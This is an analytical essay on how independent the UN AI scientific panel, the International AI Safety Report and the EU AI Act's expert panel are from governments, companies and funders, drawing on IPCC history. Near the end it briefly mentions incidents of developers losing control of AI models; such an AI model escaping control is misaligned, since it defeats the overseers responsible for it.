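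Neznamov isn't the only member with such ties. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The members differ mostly in what might happen to them if they annoyed their governments. Matsuo, a Tokyo professor, would presumably lose his committee post but keep his university job. That is a reason to worry more about some members than others, but it isn't evidence that Neznamov has ever followed an instruction.

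Four other members work mainly for American technology companies: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Oweke writes that during the negotiations, governments disagreed about how much distance to put between the panel and states, but broadly agreed on keeping the big companies at a distance. He doubts that they have succeeded, and notes that some of these companies have faced accusations of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

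The usual defence of giving these companies seats is that the people who build AI know things that academics don't, and that each company has only one seat. The first report doesn't settle whether those seats bias the panel. Its summary uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what AI has done for science. Almost any panel would have picked that example, so it is no sign of bias. The summary also warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", a warning the companies are unlikely to have asked for.

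### Promises, declarations and donors

The General Assembly's resolution doesn't ban instructions to the panel's members. But according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN treats them as "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This promise is close to the central bankers' clause, except that governments haven't promised not to try to instruct the members.

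Personal-capacity status has some legal force. In 1984 Romania nominated Dumitru Mazilu to a UN human rights body whose members served in a personal capacity. The body asked him for a report on young people's rights. Romania then stopped him from travelling to Geneva to present it, and claimed that he was ill. In December 1989 the International Court of Justice advised that the UN's protections for experts on mission covered him, even against his own state. The regime fell a week later, so we don't know whether it would have complied. A member's promise to take no instructions does not stop their government from blocking their travel.

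The resolution makes members declare their conflicts of interest but doesn't require the UN to publish the declarations. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the practice of other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' interests. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish every declaration and set up a committee that can exclude members from particular topics.

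At the June briefing, the EU's representative asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest when so many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national institutes. Ressa listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can see documents or attend meetings. These are sensible protections against outsiders, but they don't explain what happens when a member has a conflict. She said members raise concerns about undue influence among themselves. That may well work, but nobody outside the panel can check.

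Donors could also influence the panel. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The UN has named them but has not disclosed the amounts or conditions of their funding, as Tucker and colleagues complain. All three countries have nationals on the panel, but so do 34 others. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after an investigation into the panel's links with funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

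The members also depend on governments as a group. At the June briefing, Bengio asked member states for money to hold more meetings in person, and they questioned him about independence in the same session. The Assembly can decide whether the panel continues on its present terms during a review at its session that begins in 2027. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report is due before a UN meeting in May 2027, so governments will have read it before the review. A fixed three-year term protects a member from one angry government, but it doesn't protect the forty members from the pressure to please governments because they all want the panel to survive.

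### A first report without recorded dissent

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. Members divided themselves among seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety. They met for three days in Madrid and held more than 60 meetings online. Any member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings.

According to the report, the panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Bengio told the Assembly that the members had planned to let each person sign off on the whole text or refuse at the end, and to state any refusal in the report. Nobody refused. The report instead has a disclaimer that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that nobody need endorse every point.

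There is no public record of any member disagreeing with any sentence. Tucker and colleagues regard this as a failure to do what the mandate requires, since forty experts from different fields must have disagreed about something. Ressa came close to confirming that they had when she told the Assembly about "moments of hair-tearing frustration" and said that when forty scientists must agree, "you build toward the center". In February the UK urged members to publish how they would handle differences of opinion, and it was still asking in June.

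Ressa said national differences had not been the hard part, and that members reached consensus across them remarkably easily. If that is right, it counts against the delegate view, which predicts that members will divide according to their appointers' interests. But she was describing her own panel to the governments that can end it, so she may have had reason to emphasize agreement. The wording of the text may also have made agreement easier. Members from China, Russia and Iran support the warning about authoritarian capture, but it names no country, so it gives governments little to object to.

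Another of her remarks suggests a division that does resemble the one between governments. The debate in Madrid ran "from risks to opportunities", and she described the members from developing countries as a strong voice for the opportunities. At the same briefing, India asked the panel to give equal attention to opportunities, and Morocco asked it to report what AI does for development as well as the risks. Members could agree with their governments without being instructed or pressured. A researcher in Kampala who sees clinics without doctors every week may think about AI in medicine much as the Ugandan government does, for the same reason.

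The choice of topics may reflect panel members' research interests rather than their nationality. Tucker and colleagues ask why the report emphasizes the most advanced models and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems, and note that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, and the emphasis may be right, given how fast the models are improving. But a scientist's research agenda is also a loyalty, and rules about instructions don't cover it.

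### What governments did to the climate panel's figures

No government approves the UN panel's text. According to CTV News, the panel's founders want it to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for global warming. The IPCC, however, gives governments a role at both the start and the end of its process.

Governments and approved observer organisations nominate the IPCC's authors. The Bureau, a committee of scientists whom governments elect, then selects among the nominees, and for the sixth assessment it chose 721 of 2,858. The authors spend years on drafts and answer comments from experts and governments. Government delegates then review the *summary for policymakers* and must reach consensus on each line. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters without editing them line by line.

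This procedure is slow, with six or seven years between assessments, but it lets researchers compare the same findings before and after governments have handled them, which no AI panel does.

In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on how to cut emissions. The authors' draft included figures that showed emissions by country income group. Such figures attribute much of the recent growth in emissions to upper-middle-income countries, which included China. The UN's 1992 climate treaty had instead divided countries into developed ones, which had special duties, and all others, and governments were about to negotiate its successor in Paris. Some governments objected to the new grouping, and the delegates removed the figures. The data by income group stayed in the technical summary and the full report, which fewer ministers read.

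Several of the authors then argued about it in the journal *Science*. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, in *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (2014), regretted the loss and wanted scholars to develop better ways of grouping countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014) that the report authors' choice of groups had not been neutral. Charts that group countries by income and by past emissions can both be accurate but suggest that different countries should act. On that view, the delegates were partly correcting a political choice that the scientists hadn't realized they were making.

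Both sides have a point, but the second argument doesn't justify the delegates' decision to leave every grouping out of the summary. If one grouping is loaded, the remedy is to show two or three. It seems more likely that several governments preferred no chart to one that might hurt them in Paris.

The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained about another part of the same summary in an open letter. Governments had cut about three-quarters of the text on his subject, because they had to remove any passage that made even one delegation uncomfortable. He suggested calling it a "Summary by Policymakers". He blamed the procedure for giving the last word to people with national interests to defend, and thought the delegates were doing their job.

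This suggests that states change the text mainly at the approval stage. Governments nominate most IPCC authors, but these three still criticised governments in public. They didn't split neatly by country either, since Dubash worked in New Delhi and his two co-authors in the United States. The evidence is lopsided, though, because researchers can trace a deleted figure, but not a figure that a cautious scientist never drew or an outspoken scientist whom no government nominated.

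Governments have also tried to replace the people on these panels, mostly the leaders. In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could get the IPCC's chair, Robert Watson, replaced. The next year the United States backed Rajendra Pachauri of India, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49. Many developing countries had their own reason to support Pachauri, who would be the first chair from a developing country, so the vote doesn't prove that the memo worked.

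More recently, in February 2025, the Trump administration kept Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and an elected co-chair of an IPCC working group, from attending a planning meeting in China. It had no power over her IPCC seat, but it could keep her away without a vote because it was her employer.

One advantage of the approval stage is that a government that has agreed to every line of a summary can't easily claim afterwards that the scientists made it up. Oweke describes a balance in which too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility and too little makes it irrelevant to decision-makers. The UN panel's designers favoured credibility. Developing countries had asked for a way to give the panel administrative guidance and for more say over nominations, but richer countries opposed any channel that governments could use to influence it.

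### Advisers from governments, writers from elsewhere

The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio also chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Governments nominate the writers' advisers but not the writers.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one representative to its Expert Advisory Panel. The independent experts who wrote the report had "full discretion" over its content. According to a note in the report, the advisers provided "technical feedback only".

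Governments chose different kinds of adviser for the *International AI Safety Report*. A list from July 2025 names a professor from the University of São Paulo for Brazil and, for Canada, its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, whose job is to advise the government. The list calls them "nominated representatives", and they are also supposed to promote the findings at home. Their role is close to a delegate's, but without a vote. Nemer could tell the writers that a passage was wrong or would displease the Canadian government, and they could still keep it. We would need the drafts and the comments to know how often such comments changed the text.

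IISD, a research institute that reports on international negotiations, names 28 countries besides the UK on the advisory panel, and the United States is not among them. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a commentary from equitablefutures, describes this as the United States walking away from global AI safety. Whatever its reason, the United States could not remove a sentence from the report by staying away, because governments have no vote on the text. At an IPCC approval session, an unhappy American delegation could have bargained over every line. However, the report now lacks the backing of the country where most of the leading AI companies are.

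The UK has much more influence than any other government. It commissioned the report, chose its chair and houses its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute. The institute tests AI models itself, so a chapter on how well such testing works would touch on its own record. There is no sign that the institute has interfered, and Bengio would damage his reputation by letting it. In Alter's terms, he looks like a trustee, someone chosen for the standing he already had.

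A shared chair also links the two panels. Ressa told the Assembly that the UN panel had relied on the safety report's synthesis of risks. Agreement between the panels shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

### The EU's panel and its only client

The AI Act sets stricter membership rules for the EU's scientific panel than the UN panel has. The European Commission held an open call and picked sixty experts itself. The experts must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, so four of the UN panel's members would have trouble qualifying in their present jobs. The EU experts' declarations of interest must also be public, unlike those of the UN panel's members.

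States have a smaller role in selecting members here than in the IPCC. A national can fill their country's guaranteed place without the government's nomination, though the government can encourage a like-minded expert to apply.

The difficulty is the experts' relationship with the Commission, which appoints them and decides after 24 months whether to renew them. They mainly advise the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The panel's most important power is to send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter duties. The Commission can then investigate the model after informing the AI Board.

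Suppose that in early 2028 three experts want to issue an alert about a model that the AI Office has already cleared. The alert would embarrass the officials who are about to decide whether to give those experts second terms, which could discourage them even if nobody mentioned it. Experts with secure university jobs and good reputations might not care, and the Commission would look bad if it dropped people for doing what the Act asks of them. But the prospect of reappointment would still give experts a reason to stay silent, and a single longer term would remove it.

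The panel doesn't appear to have publicly issued an alert so far. Its special meeting in October about developers losing control of their models was the obvious occasion for one. The lack of an alert is hard to interpret because the Commission already knew about the incidents, and alerts are most useful when the Commission is unaware of a problem.

### Scoring the three panels

The ratings below are a judgement of how well each arrangement protects the people who write from those who choose, pay or employ them.

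| | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report* | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Partial: open call, but governments may nominate and UN officials draw up the list | Fairly strong: governments nominate advisers, not writers, though the UK chose the chair | Partial: open call, but the Commission chooses alone |
| Pay | Weak: members keep their jobs, some at AI companies, and donors fund the work | Unclear for the writers; the UK funds and houses the secretariat | Partial: members keep outside jobs, but not ones with AI providers that could affect their independence |
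| Tenure | Partial: three years, with no rule on a second term | Unclear: the work goes edition by edition | Weak: 24 months, renewable by the Commission |
| Removal | Unclear: no rule in the founding resolution | Unclear | Unclear: presumably the Commission |
| Approval of text | Strong: the panel decides, and neither the UN nor governments approve | Strong: the writers decide, after feedback from governments' advisers | Fairly strong: the panel writes its own advice, but the Commission decides what to do with it |

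The bottom row is the most reassuring, because it means governments can't edit the text, which is how they did the most visible damage to the climate panel's summary. A determined government would instead try to influence who writes it. At the UN, governments already disagreed about nominations in 2025, before anyone had read a report. The next full selection comes when the present terms end in February 2029, and by then governments will know which findings they disliked.

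The removal row has the least in it, and that gap is the easiest to fix. A short rule allowing only the panel or an independent committee to exclude a member for misconduct could be adopted now with little effort, but it will be much harder to agree on after a member has upset somebody.
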